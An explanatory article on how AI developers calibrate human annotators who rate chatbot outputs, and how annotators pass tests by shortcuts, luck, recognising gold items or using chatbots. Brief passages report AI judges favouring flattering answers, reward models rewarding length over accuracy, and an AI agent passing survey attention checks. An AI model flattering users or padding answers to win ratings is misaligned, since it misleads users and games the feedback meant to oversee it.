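# Gaming and genuine understanding in annotator calibration for human feedback

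## What is annotator calibration, and what is a pass meant to show?

Annotator calibration is the training, testing and feedback by which an organisation brings the judgements of its human assessors into line with a written standard. Developers of chatbots and other AI systems depend on such assessors, known as annotators, because nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a well-argued report. Annotators compare, rank or score what a model produces, and the developer uses their verdicts to train the model further. The guidelines lay down the criteria that annotators must apply: accuracy, say, or relevance to the question. (Statisticians also speak of calibrating probability forecasts, which is a different matter.)

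Organisers usually test annotators before they start, and often while they work. A calibration test consists of gold items, for which the organiser already has a reference answer, and its pass mark is the share of these items an annotator must get right. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), whose annotators looked for arguments with unstated premises, gives the usual purpose of calibration, which is to align judgements before the main work begins and to prevent systematic misunderstanding of the guidelines.

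### From guideline to reward model

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, showed each annotator a research question and two long AI-written reports responding to it. Their guidelines list four criteria, in order of priority when they conflict: whether the report answers the question, how useful it is, how complete it is and how coherent it is. The annotator reads both reports, picks one (ties are not allowed) and writes a sentence or two on the main reason. At least three annotators judge each pair, and the majority decides. The resulting record contains only the question, the preferred report and the rejected one.

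Such records normally go into a reward model, a model that learns from annotators' judgements to score AI outputs. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba have published about this process. The common recipe trains the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score than the rejected one. Google's Gemma team, for instance, used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores *r*:

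P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that score well. A mistaken choice therefore slightly raises the score of every answer that shares the features of the wrongly preferred one.

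Developers ask annotators for different kinds of judgement. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from 2022, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine answers at once and split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine without ties yields 36 comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker NVIDIA asked how much better one answer was, from "slightly" to "much", collected three to five opinions and averaged the three closest together. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write a scoring rubric for each question, and rewarded it in part for rubrics that ranked the human-preferred report above the other. They then used those rubrics to reward a research system during training, so annotators' choices influenced the scores of reports they never saw.

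Annotators who score on a rubric check one output against a list of criteria instead of choosing between two outputs. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave annotators AI-written browser games, each with a list of expected behaviours (7.7 on average), such as enemies moving towards the player. The annotator played the game and marked every item pass or fail, and the game's score was the share of items passed. These scores were used to check an automatic judge. A reward model can also learn from such scores by predicting one for each output and adjusting its prediction towards the annotator's. An error does less damage with a rubric, since one wrong mark among eight moves the score by an eighth, whereas a wrong choice between two answers reverses the comparison.

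### The stages of calibration

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how annotators were prepared. The benchmark is a set of test conversations between students and AI tutors, each designed to elicit a particular teaching failure, such as handing over the solution. Annotators checked the conversations to validate the benchmark rather than to train a reward model, but the steps are much the same as in feedback work.

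The annotators first read a document that defined 11 categories of risk and 48 sub-risks. They then read three worked examples for each category, one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline, each with the correct label and the reason for it. In a pilot round, each annotator labelled 30 conversations alone, or 15 in the case of crowd workers hired through the recruitment platform Prolific. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and settled boundary cases; the crowd workers did this in a shared document, with replies from a moderator. To proceed to the main task, annotators had to match at least 80% of the gold labels on the pilot round (24 out of 30, or 12 out of 15). The pilot both showed the organisers where annotators read the guidelines differently and served as the annotators' test.

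A separate qualification test also had a pass mark of 80%. Its ten items came from a pool that Hazra and colleagues kept out of the benchmark. Twenty-four of the 33 crowd workers passed, as did six of the seven undergraduates and all three doctoral students.

Many organisers keep testing annotators after admission by hiding gold items among the ordinary work. Appen, which runs a data annotation platform, bases its quality control on this practice. Its *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow* distinguishes two settings. In quiz mode, contributors (Appen's word for annotators) answer only test questions before they enter a job. In work mode, test questions appear among the ordinary items at an interval the customer chooses. If a customer uses both modes, the same minimum accuracy applies to entry and to continued work. Appen removes any contributor who drops below it and disregards all of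 that person's answers. An answer is correct if it matches the customer's own, as Appen's *Quality Management* explains, and someone with a better record replaces the discarded judgements.

The customer's answer may be wrong. Contributors can contest a test question, and if the customer edits or disables it, the scores of everyone who missed it change, so someone who had failed out may resume work. If too many people miss and contest the questions, Appen pauses the job.

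Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job. Each contributor sees a question only once, so a larger stock lets people do more work before the questions run out. The questions should look exactly like the rest of the data, and on a yes-or-no task the correct answers should split evenly so that always clicking "yes" gives no advantage. Each question should also include a written reason for its answer, which contributors see when they get it wrong. Appen wants the questions to teach as well as test, but these aims conflict. A customer who worries that contributors are sharing questions can hide the answers, but then contributors do not find out that they have met a test question and cannot learn from their mistakes.

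*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, required candidates to score 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory exam, then reach a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.75 with the gold labels on 50 practice items. The Polish language-model project *PLLuM* (2025) admitted annotators to live annotation only if their agreement with expert labels met a threshold. A theory exam can establish that a candidate knows the criteria, but practice items come closer to showing whether the candidate uses them.

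### What the AI laboratories disclose

The most informative accounts from the best-known chatbot developers are old. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) goes back to InstructGPT, from 2022, for which OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and applied a soft cut-off to candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The researchers openly said that the target was their own preferences. Anthropic, in the same year, did not filter annotators by agreement. Meta's 2023 account of Llama 2 describes a multi-step assessment that included a test of whether candidates understood the guidelines, though Chalkidis notes that it may have covered only the people who wrote model answers, not those who compared them.

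Chalkidis found nothing further on how annotators were selected or prepared in OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 onwards, and nothing for Alibaba's Qwen. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude 4, which lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among the training material. The crowd-work clause in the later card for Claude Opus 4.8, reproduced by ConductAtlas, covers types of work, pay and conditions, but not tests. Academic papers often omit these details too. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers on language technology. They found that the papers reported annotator training for 18.7% of the tasks and released guidelines for 34.1%. They do not assume that annotators received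 no training when a paper doesn't mention it.

The Chinese company Tencent is a welcome exception. Its study with two universities, by Lv and colleagues, includes the guidelines in full. All 16 annotators held at least a master's degree. Each judged 20 practice pairs with gold labels that the researchers had agreed on after long discussion. Annotators had to match at least 80% of these labels and then get through a debriefing with the lead annotator. During the main work, 5% of every batch consisted of gold pairs, and annotators had to stop and retrain if their accuracy on those pairs fell below 80% over a sliding window of 50 items.

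This is a serious procedure, but it has some weaknesses. The hidden gold pairs came from the calibration set, so annotators may have seen pairs they had already judged and discussed. The window is also hard to interpret. If it counts all items, it contains only two or three gold pairs, and one mistake puts an annotator below the threshold. If it counts only gold pairs, it spans nearly all of an annotator's work on the project.

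### What a pass is supposed to license

By itself, a pass shows only that someone gave the expected answer on a certain number of items. Organisers use it to infer that the person will judge correctly on a much larger body of work that nobody will check item by item. In the Tencent study, annotators needed 16 matches out of 20 to qualify for work that came to more than 1,000 judgements per annotator (at least three on each of 5,651 pairs, shared among 16 people). In the study by Hazra and colleagues, a crowd worker had to pass a ten-item qualification test before working on 150 conversations.

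The inference is sound only if several conditions hold. The reference answers must be the ones the criteria require, and the gold items must resemble the work to come. There must also be enough gold items to make luck an unlikely explanation, and ten or 20 may not be enough. The annotator must work the same way when they aren't being tested. Most importantly, the annotator must have matched the reference answers by applying the criteria. If something else produced the matches, there is no reason to expect correct answers on items where it would lead to a different answer than the criteria.

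Understanding here means applying the criteria correctly to new cases, including those where a shortcut gives a different answer. A shortcut is a simple rule, such as "choose the longer answer", that often leads to the same verdict as the criteria. Reciting the guidelines is not enough to show understanding, and an annotator may understand the criteria but struggle to explain a verdict. Annotators who understand the criteria still make some mistakes because they misread things or get tired.

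Gaming means deliberately passing the test without applying the criteria, for instance by getting the answers from a colleague. Education researchers use the word similarly. Hazra and colleagues cite a long history of research on students who exploit the hints and answer patterns of tutoring software to advance with minimal thought, and who learn less as a result.

An annotator can pass calibration without understanding the guidelines and without gaming the test. Suppose an annotator reads the guidelines carefully and studies worked examples in which the more accurate answer happens to be the more detailed one. This person may sincerely conclude that detail is a sign of accuracy and apply that belief in good faith. Lv and colleagues warned their annotators, all of them highly educated, against this kind of error, including favouring length, rich formatting or a large number of citations.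 A cheat who has worked out that length usually wins will submit the same answers as the sincere annotator, so their scores will not distinguish them. The two need different remedies, because better examples may correct the sincere annotator's belief, while the cheat already knows what is wrong with the rule.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a guideline tells annotators to prefer the more accurate of two answers, and the longer answer is more accurate in 70% of pairs. The more accurate answer appears first half the time, and so does the longer one, so favouring a position gains nothing. Some annotators always pick the longer answer. Others apply the guideline carefully and are right 85% of the time. Careful annotators are equally likely to err on every pair, whichever answer is longer, and their errors coincide with a colleague's only by chance. The expected results over 1,000 pairs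 are as follows.

| Annotator | Correct on the 700 pairs where the longer answer is more accurate | Correct on the 300 pairs where the shorter answer is more accurate | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 700 | 0 | 700 (70%) |
| Careful | 595 | 255 | 850 (85%) |

The two annotators differ more than their overall figures suggest. The careful annotator makes 150 errors, of which 105 wrongly favour the shorter answer and 45 the longer. The other makes 300, all favouring the longer. Length perfectly predicts this second annotator's verdicts, so a reward model trained on them would gain nothing by also taking accuracy into account. A chatbot trained against that reward model would be rewarded for writing longer answers but not for checking its facts.

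On the 700 pairs where the longer answer is also the more accurate, the annotator who ignores the guideline even outscores the one who follows it. Only the other 300 reveal that the annotator is using a shortcut. A conflict item is a gold item on which the criteria and a known shortcut give different answers. The number of conflict items in a test can determine who passes. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, as in the Tencent study, an annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass if the test contains four conflict items or fewer. A test with the same proportion of conflict items as the work would contain six.

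## How can an annotator pass without understanding the criteria?

Some annotators pass by always picking the longer answer. Others guess well, remember the answers, work out what the grader likes, recognise the gold items and try hard only on those, or let somebody else do the judging. Not all of them are cheating, and some don't realise that anything is wrong.

### Luck

A person who cannot tell which of two answers is better will match the reference half the time. Pure guessers seldom get 16 out of 20, but an annotator who half understands the guidelines needs far fewer lucky guesses to reach that score. Retakes raise each person's chance of passing by luck, and a large pool of applicants makes it more likely that someone will.

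Annotators can also pass by luck, when the test happens not to cover a criterion they have misunderstood. Hazra and colleagues defined 11 categories of risk, but their qualification test had only ten items. If each item tested only one category, at least one category went untested, and someone who had misread it could still have got full marks. An annotator can pass this way without intending to, and would find it hard to notice, because passing seems to confirm that they read the guidelines correctly.

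### Surface shortcuts

Judging an answer by its appearance saves a lot of work. An annotator can see at a glance that it is long, neatly formatted or confident, but finding out whether it is true may take fifteen minutes of searching. Annotators who let a first impression from these visible features shape the rest of their judgment may sincerely believe that they have checked the answer.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied the effect of a confident tone. They had five chatbot models answer the same kinds of request authoritatively, cautiously or without special instructions, and hid the instructions from the annotators. Crowd workers marked the errors they found in each answer. The researchers then checked about 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the results for factual errors, leaving out answers in which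 the model refused the request:

| Instruction to the model | Answers crowd workers marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate in ordinary answers, less than a tenth in authoritative ones and more than half in cautious ones. The researchers' figures are rough, because the experiment also varied how complex the language was and its 300 answers were spread over five styles, or about 60 for each. Hosking and colleagues also concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased, but only a great deal of bias could produce a gap this large.

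The annotators were paying attention. In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different question, and annotators rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. An organiser who used this check as a calibration test would have passed nearly everyone. Yet the annotators also marked the misplaced answers down for factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. Their poor overall impression of these answers seems to have lowered their ratings on unrelated criteria.

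Lack of time probably played a part. The instructions told annotators to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But annotators earned 60 pence a pair, and their median earnings were above £13 an hour, so a typical annotator spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, which is too little time to look up many facts.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to write each piece of legal work at three levels of quality, and recruited 51 practising lawyers to evaluate the results. Always choosing the longer version would identify the intended winner in 99.3% of pairs, whereas the lawyers who compared pairs identified it in 66.9%. If a calibration test used these pairs and had a pass mark of 80%, an annotator who only counted words would pass it and the average lawyer would fail.

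The lawyers evidently did more than count words, since that alone would have scored 99%, but length did sway them. Yang and colleagues had 12 of them judge pairs again after replacing the weaker version with a new one that was longer than the excellent version. Across 300 judgements, the share favouring the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 11 to 41 percentage points). Yang and colleagues caution that longer legal work may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting a document to a target length may change more than its length.

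Length can also affect whether people catch mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, a 2026 study of error detection, people answered questions after seeing a chatbot's response. When the chatbot was wrong, they were more likely to repeat its mistake if the response was short or long than if it was of medium length. Similarly, annotators may not always prefer longer responses. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

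Formatting shows a similar but weaker pattern. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from a French government website where members of the public compare chatbots. After controlling for the model and other features of the text, they found that one standard deviation more bold type was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more length with 8.3% higher odds. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that when only one answer in a pair from reward-model training data used lists or similar structure, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time.

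Neither result proves that annotators were using a shortcut, because well-formatted answers may be better. Adjusting the French rankings for presentation did not clearly bring them closer to outside tests of ability, which it might have done if formatting were only a distraction. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or flattery, while keeping the content as similar as they could. On these pairs, human preferences correlated slightly negatively with the exaggerated feature (−0.12 on average), while those of a reward model correlated positively (+0.36). People therefore resisted padding and jargon better than a model trained on human choices did. On flattery, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest differences often occur where agreeing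 with the user is appropriate.

Annotators rely on surface cues, though less than the most alarming figures suggest. Even slight reliance matters in a calibration test, because a few extra matches can decide who passes.

### Do annotators know they are using a shortcut?

People probably often don't rate answers by the qualities they say they care about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality, and then rated chatbot answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, predicted the ratings at least as well as text measures of the seven qualities did.

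People seem to have some idea of what moves them. Participants who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. Participants' stated priorities also matched their ratings better when Chen and colleagues measured a quality by how other participants perceived it, so crude text measures may explain part of the mismatch. Participants were also free to follow their own tastes, whereas annotators have guidelines. Still, the study makes it plausible that an annotator can honestly say "I chose the more informative answer" without knowing how much its length contributed to that impression.

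Some people rely on shortcuts more than others. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 crowd workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. They logged signs that workers were saving effort: spending little time, typing few words, copying phrases from the passage, or writing the correct option first. Forty-nine of the workers also took reasoning tests whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer, and their results correlated moderately with these signs.

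Workers' shortcuts affected the data. Malaviya and colleagues trained one model on questions from the third of workers who showed the most signs of taking shortcuts, and it answered 83.4% of other workers' questions correctly. A model trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers scored 86.9%. All the workers had passed an entry check, but it screened only for spam. Neither the length of the passage nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted the use of shortcuts, which counts against tiredness as the explanation. The workers were writing questions rather than judging answers, and the logged signs are only indirect evidence of what they were thinking, since a quick worker may just be good at the job.

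### Remembered and borrowed answers

An annotator who has seen a gold item before may simply recall the answer. This can happen unintentionally, as when organisers reuse practice items that annotators have already discussed. Someone who remembers the discussion cannot choose to judge the item afresh. Getting the answers from a colleague in order to pass is clearly gaming, but an annotator may also innocently discuss a difficult example with a colleague and later find it in a test.

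A remembered answer helps only with the item it belongs to, whereas a shortcut can also work on later items. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the rule "choose the longer answer" still gave the right verdict on 70% of them. Someone who passes from memory may or may not understand the criteria, so their later work could be excellent or hopeless, and the organiser can't tell which from the score.

### Predicting what the grader wants

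Reference answers reflect the tastes of the people who write them. Annotators who receive feedback may notice, for instance, that the lead annotator forgives a missing source but never a rambling introduction. They may then start asking which answer the lead would choose instead of which one the guidelines favour. New employees do much the same with a manager, and few think of it as deceit. The InstructGPT researchers came close to asking for this, since they openly wanted annotators to share their preferences.

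Predicting the grader and applying the criteria lead to different answers where the guidelines leave room for interpretation. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives an example from PRISM where a chatbot avoided saying whether Kanye West was a good role model. Equivalent content received ratings of 87 and 54. A reader could defend the high rating by calling the reply balanced, or the low one by calling it evasive. An annotator who knows which view the grader takes will match the reference answer, while another who understands the guidelines just as well may miss it.

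An annotator can learn to predict the grader's answers without intending to deceive anyone. This becomes gaming when annotators believe the criteria require one answer but give the one they expect from the grader in order to pass. In either case, the skill may be of little use once someone else sets the reference answers or the work includes cases where the grader's preferences are unknown.

### Recognising the gold items

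Hidden gold items are meant to sample an annotator's ordinary work, but they cannot if the annotator recognises them and takes more care over them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that workers who pool information can infer which items belong to a small, repeated gold set. In their experiment, workers who knew which items were likely to be gold spent more time on them but did not neglect the rest.

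That second finding is evidence against the assumption that annotators will save effort whenever they can. Even so, if they spend extra time on gold items, they may be more accurate on those items than on others, and the organiser will then overestimate the quality of the whole batch. This can happen even when the rest of their work is decent. When annotators do save effort, how much they save will depend on the reward for exceeding the pass mark.

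An annotator can notice a gold item by accident, since it may look older or tidier than the items around it. Suspecting a test, the annotator may then slow down without having planned to. Reserving effort for such items and putting less into the rest, however, does take intent.

### Handing the judgement to someone or something else

An annotator may also submit a verdict from a friend or an AI tool. This is always deliberate but not always dishonest. If the rules do not cover chatbots, an annotator may regard one as a kind of reference book. An annotator is gaming the calibration if they submit the chatbot's verdict as their own judgement while knowing that the organiser wants an unaided answer.

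The score then measures the helper's ability. If the same helper also does the later work, the score may predict the quality of that work fairly well, though the organiser is paying for human judgement and not getting it. If the annotator has help only during the test, the score predicts very little about the later work. An AI helper also has its own preferences. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the more flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. An annotator who would not have preferred the flattering version could end up submitting verdicts that favour it.

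### Goodhart's law and its four variants

All these routes depend on the gap between a score and what it is supposed to measure. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone puts pressure on it for control. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar idea, arguably before Goodhart. His version is closer to the case of annotators because it concerns how people react. He argued that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more it will attract corruption and distort the process it is meant to monitor.

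Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separated four ways this can happen. In their basic model, the organiser cannot observe the goal *G*, so they use a measure *M* instead and accept every case in which *M* reaches some threshold. A pass mark works this way, with understanding as the goal and the test score as the measure.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random noise:

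*M* = *G* + noise

An applicant can pass by luck, because selecting for high values of *M*, here the test score, also selects people whose scores were raised by chance. Suppose applicants average 75% on a test, and half the variance in their scores comes from chance. In the simplest model, with normally distributed ability and noise, someone who scores 85% has an expected true accuracy of 80%. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any imperfect measure, though a longer test reduces the noise.

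The harm from relying on a noisy score depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that normally distributed noise has only a weak effect, while noise with a sufficiently heavy tail can make the goal decline as the measure rises among the highest scores. Guessing on a fixed number of items doesn't produce such a tail, so luck alone should make a high score weaker evidence of understanding, but not evidence against it.

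Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Perfect scores may be an example. An annotator who is right 85% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 4% chance of matching all 20 reference answers, so people who knew the answers beforehand may be heavily over-represented among those with perfect scores. Surface shortcuts fit this variant more loosely. A rule about length may work on the gold items and fail on later work because the answers have changed, whether or not the annotator's score was extreme.

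In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, so that their scores on two tests no longer correlate as they did before. Similarly, an organiser who coaches annotators on reused items can raise their scores because they remember the answers, while their understanding may not improve. The analogy is weaker if the coaching also teaches them the criteria.

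Length is another example, from a later stage of the process. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model that has learned to score length, when the longer answers are good because they are informative. An annotator who uses length as a shortcut has not yet changed any answers, since they already exist. The causal failure comes when training starts to produce longer answers regardless of whether they are more informative.

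Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from the organiser's. Annotators fit this description when they deliberately borrow answers to pass, save their effort for gold items they recognise, or secretly let someone or something else make the judgements. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a perhaps legendary episode in colonial India, when the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Paying annotators to match reference answers can likewise produce matches by means the organiser didn't intend.

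"Adversarial" doesn't fit annotators who predict the grader very well, because they may want exactly what the organiser wants and be mistaken about how to provide it. The word also seems harsh for the workers in the study by Checco and colleagues, who took extra care over likely gold items but also did the rest of the job.

Manheim and Garrabrant note that the variants often occur together, and an annotator can easily use several routes on a single test. An annotator might match 12 reference answers by choosing the longer response, three by luck and one by remembering a colleague's remark. The total, 16 out of 20, was enough to qualify for the Tencent study.

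## Does this happen in commercial annotation work?

Some gaming does happen. Annotators have admitted to a journalist that they used a chatbot for the work or picked answers at random, and researchers have found many crowd workers submitting text that AI appears to have written. Nobody outside the industry knows how common this is among the people who rate answers for AI labs. The evidence about them is mostly leaked instructions and individual workers' accounts.

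### Annotators who rate ChatGPT's answers

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published two reports on the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. The first, Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), relies on internal documents and an interview with someone who does the work. Hundreds of contractors read real users' prompts, summarise what they think each user wants, and rate and critique a set of possible answers. The job therefore includes writing, which affects how supervisors catch people who use AI.

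Eight days later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors had lost this kind of work for using AI to do it. Cox had obtained more internal documents, one of which mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors, and interviewed three people working on various OpenAI projects. Two of them said employers had dismissed people for using AI. One said this happened "all the time" and was the surest way to be thrown off a project quickly. Another contractor admitted using AI for "a little boost" and shared an apparent termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work.

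The documents are good evidence that the organisers expect annotators to use AI and assign people to look for it. The interviews make it very likely that some annotators do use it. We can't estimate how many from the interviews, because they cover only a few contractors, all anonymous, and one contractor's description of the number caught as "tons" doesn't give us a rate.

Some contractors review the work of others and are told not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because such tools are unreliable. Instead, they look at the overall pattern, including repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion. Most of these signs appear only in writing. An annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better, then writes the critique unaided, shows few of these signs except speed, and can hide that by waiting before submitting. Reviewers are therefore probably better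 at catching annotators who use AI to write their comments than those who use it to choose the answer.

The instructions also tell reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because annotators who know the signs can hide them more easily. This is sensible, but it means an innocent annotator who works fast and often uses dashes has no way to rebut the suspicion.

Two of Cox's interviewees worked for Mercor, a company that recruits contractors for AI training. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have used AI for a task. The statement does not include the number of removals. OpenAI did not give 404 Media a detailed reply, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training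 Work*.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes paid no attention and chose at random, and sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

A single annotator who guesses or deliberately chooses wrong answers could considerably affect the items they judge. Suppose three annotators judge each pair of answers and the majority decides. If each is right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 94% of pairs. If one of them is replaced by someone who chooses at random, this falls to 85%, the same as one careful annotator working alone. If the replacement is equally skilled but always picks the answer that seems worse, it falls to 76%. The harm to the whole dataset depends on how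 many items the saboteur judges.

An annotator who deliberately chooses the worst answer has to know what a good one looks like, so this contractor may well have understood the criteria and could have passed a calibration test honestly. Even a perfect entrance test of understanding would not expose such an annotator, but hidden gold items should do so later if the annotator doesn't recognise them.

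### Pay, deadlines and unclear rules

Most annotators presumably don't want to sabotage anything, but their working conditions can make passing calibration more valuable to them than understanding the guidelines. They need to pass to get paid, and they may not be paid for time spent studying.

The fullest evidence on these conditions comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy organisation TechEquity. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer. The introduction to their questionnaire, the *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, lists support for organisations that build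 worker power as one aim. The respondents also included content writers and other workers who don't judge AI outputs. Their answers show which problems exist, but the percentages may not hold for annotators in general.

Only 14% of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, while 36% called them very unclear. More than half (53%) received no pay for qualification tests, and 26% received none for training. Someone who worked for several platforms described passing an unpaid test and then getting no work. Under those terms, an applicant who spends an extra evening studying the guidelines may earn nothing for it, which makes using a colleague's list of answers more attractive.

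Training was often poor as well. Some 36% of respondents called it ineffective, and 15% highly effective. The report's summary puts the share who regularly receive tasks they aren't adequately trained for at 87%, but this counts everyone except the 13% who said it never happened. A fairer figure is the 46% who said it happened several times a week or more. (The report is careless elsewhere too, describing 31% as "nearly a quarter".)

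The interviews and written comments help explain how someone can keep a good score without learning much. A worker in Texas who rated AI responses for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm, had to reach 97% accuracy after almost no training, using documents that didn't cover the range of responses to be rated. A worker at another firm, Telus, said the employer tested raters weekly but trained them only for ordinary tasks. When the guidelines don't settle a case, an annotator who wants to keep the job has good reason to find out what the checker wants.

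Guidelines can also change faster than people can learn them. One fact-checker described three or four revisions in quick succession, which wasted hundreds of hours of work. An annotator who understood the first version might do worse on the next test than a colleague who had merely asked around for the latest answers.

Under time limits, careful judgement can mean unpaid work. Of the respondents, 69% had to work to an estimated time per task, and more than half of these said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker gave the example of having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no pay for extra time. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Bianet's more recent *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) describes a communications expert whose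 client sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

This evidence suggests that conscientious annotators can lose money by following the guidelines, and that even honest ones may judge responses by length or tone when under time pressure. It doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

Annotators may also have to judge subjects they haven't passed a test in. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a report by the technology site TechCrunch on internal guidance for GlobalLogic's raters. Previously, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they were not to skip such prompts, but to rate the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge.

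Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. That is a reasonable defence if Google uses the notes and treats the rating as partial. But if a rating is used to judge the whole answer, an annotator who can't check the mathematics will have judged it largely by its presentation. Passing a calibration test on everyday questions is weak evidence that the same person can rate a proof well.

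### How many crowd workers use AI?

Crowd workers on research platforms are easier to study than the laboratories' contractors. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of AI use on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They paid 44 workers a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. Because GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries they had produced with ChatGPT, they trained their own classifier on AI-written summaries and on human ones from before ChatGPT. It labelled between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on the confidence threshold. As a check, they recorded keystrokes and found that the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting.

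A sample of 46 is small, but a larger experiment gave similar results. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues set the same kind of task on Prolific, first for 168 workers and then for 720 (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated that workers used AI for about 28% to 35% of summaries when the instructions didn't mention it. Directly asking workers not to use it, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text, reduced the estimate from 28% to 16%. Self-reports weren't much use for detecting AI use. Only 11 of the 31 workers who showed near-certain signs of it, such as an impossibly fast time or stray text from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

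These workers were writing summaries, which chatbots do well and people find tedious, and in the first round nobody had told them not to use AI. The figures are also more than three years old, and Veselovsky and colleagues expected them to become outdated quickly.

AI systems can now fill in an entire survey without human help. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that gave coherent answers and passed attention checks, the questions researchers include to catch careless respondents. In an abstract reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

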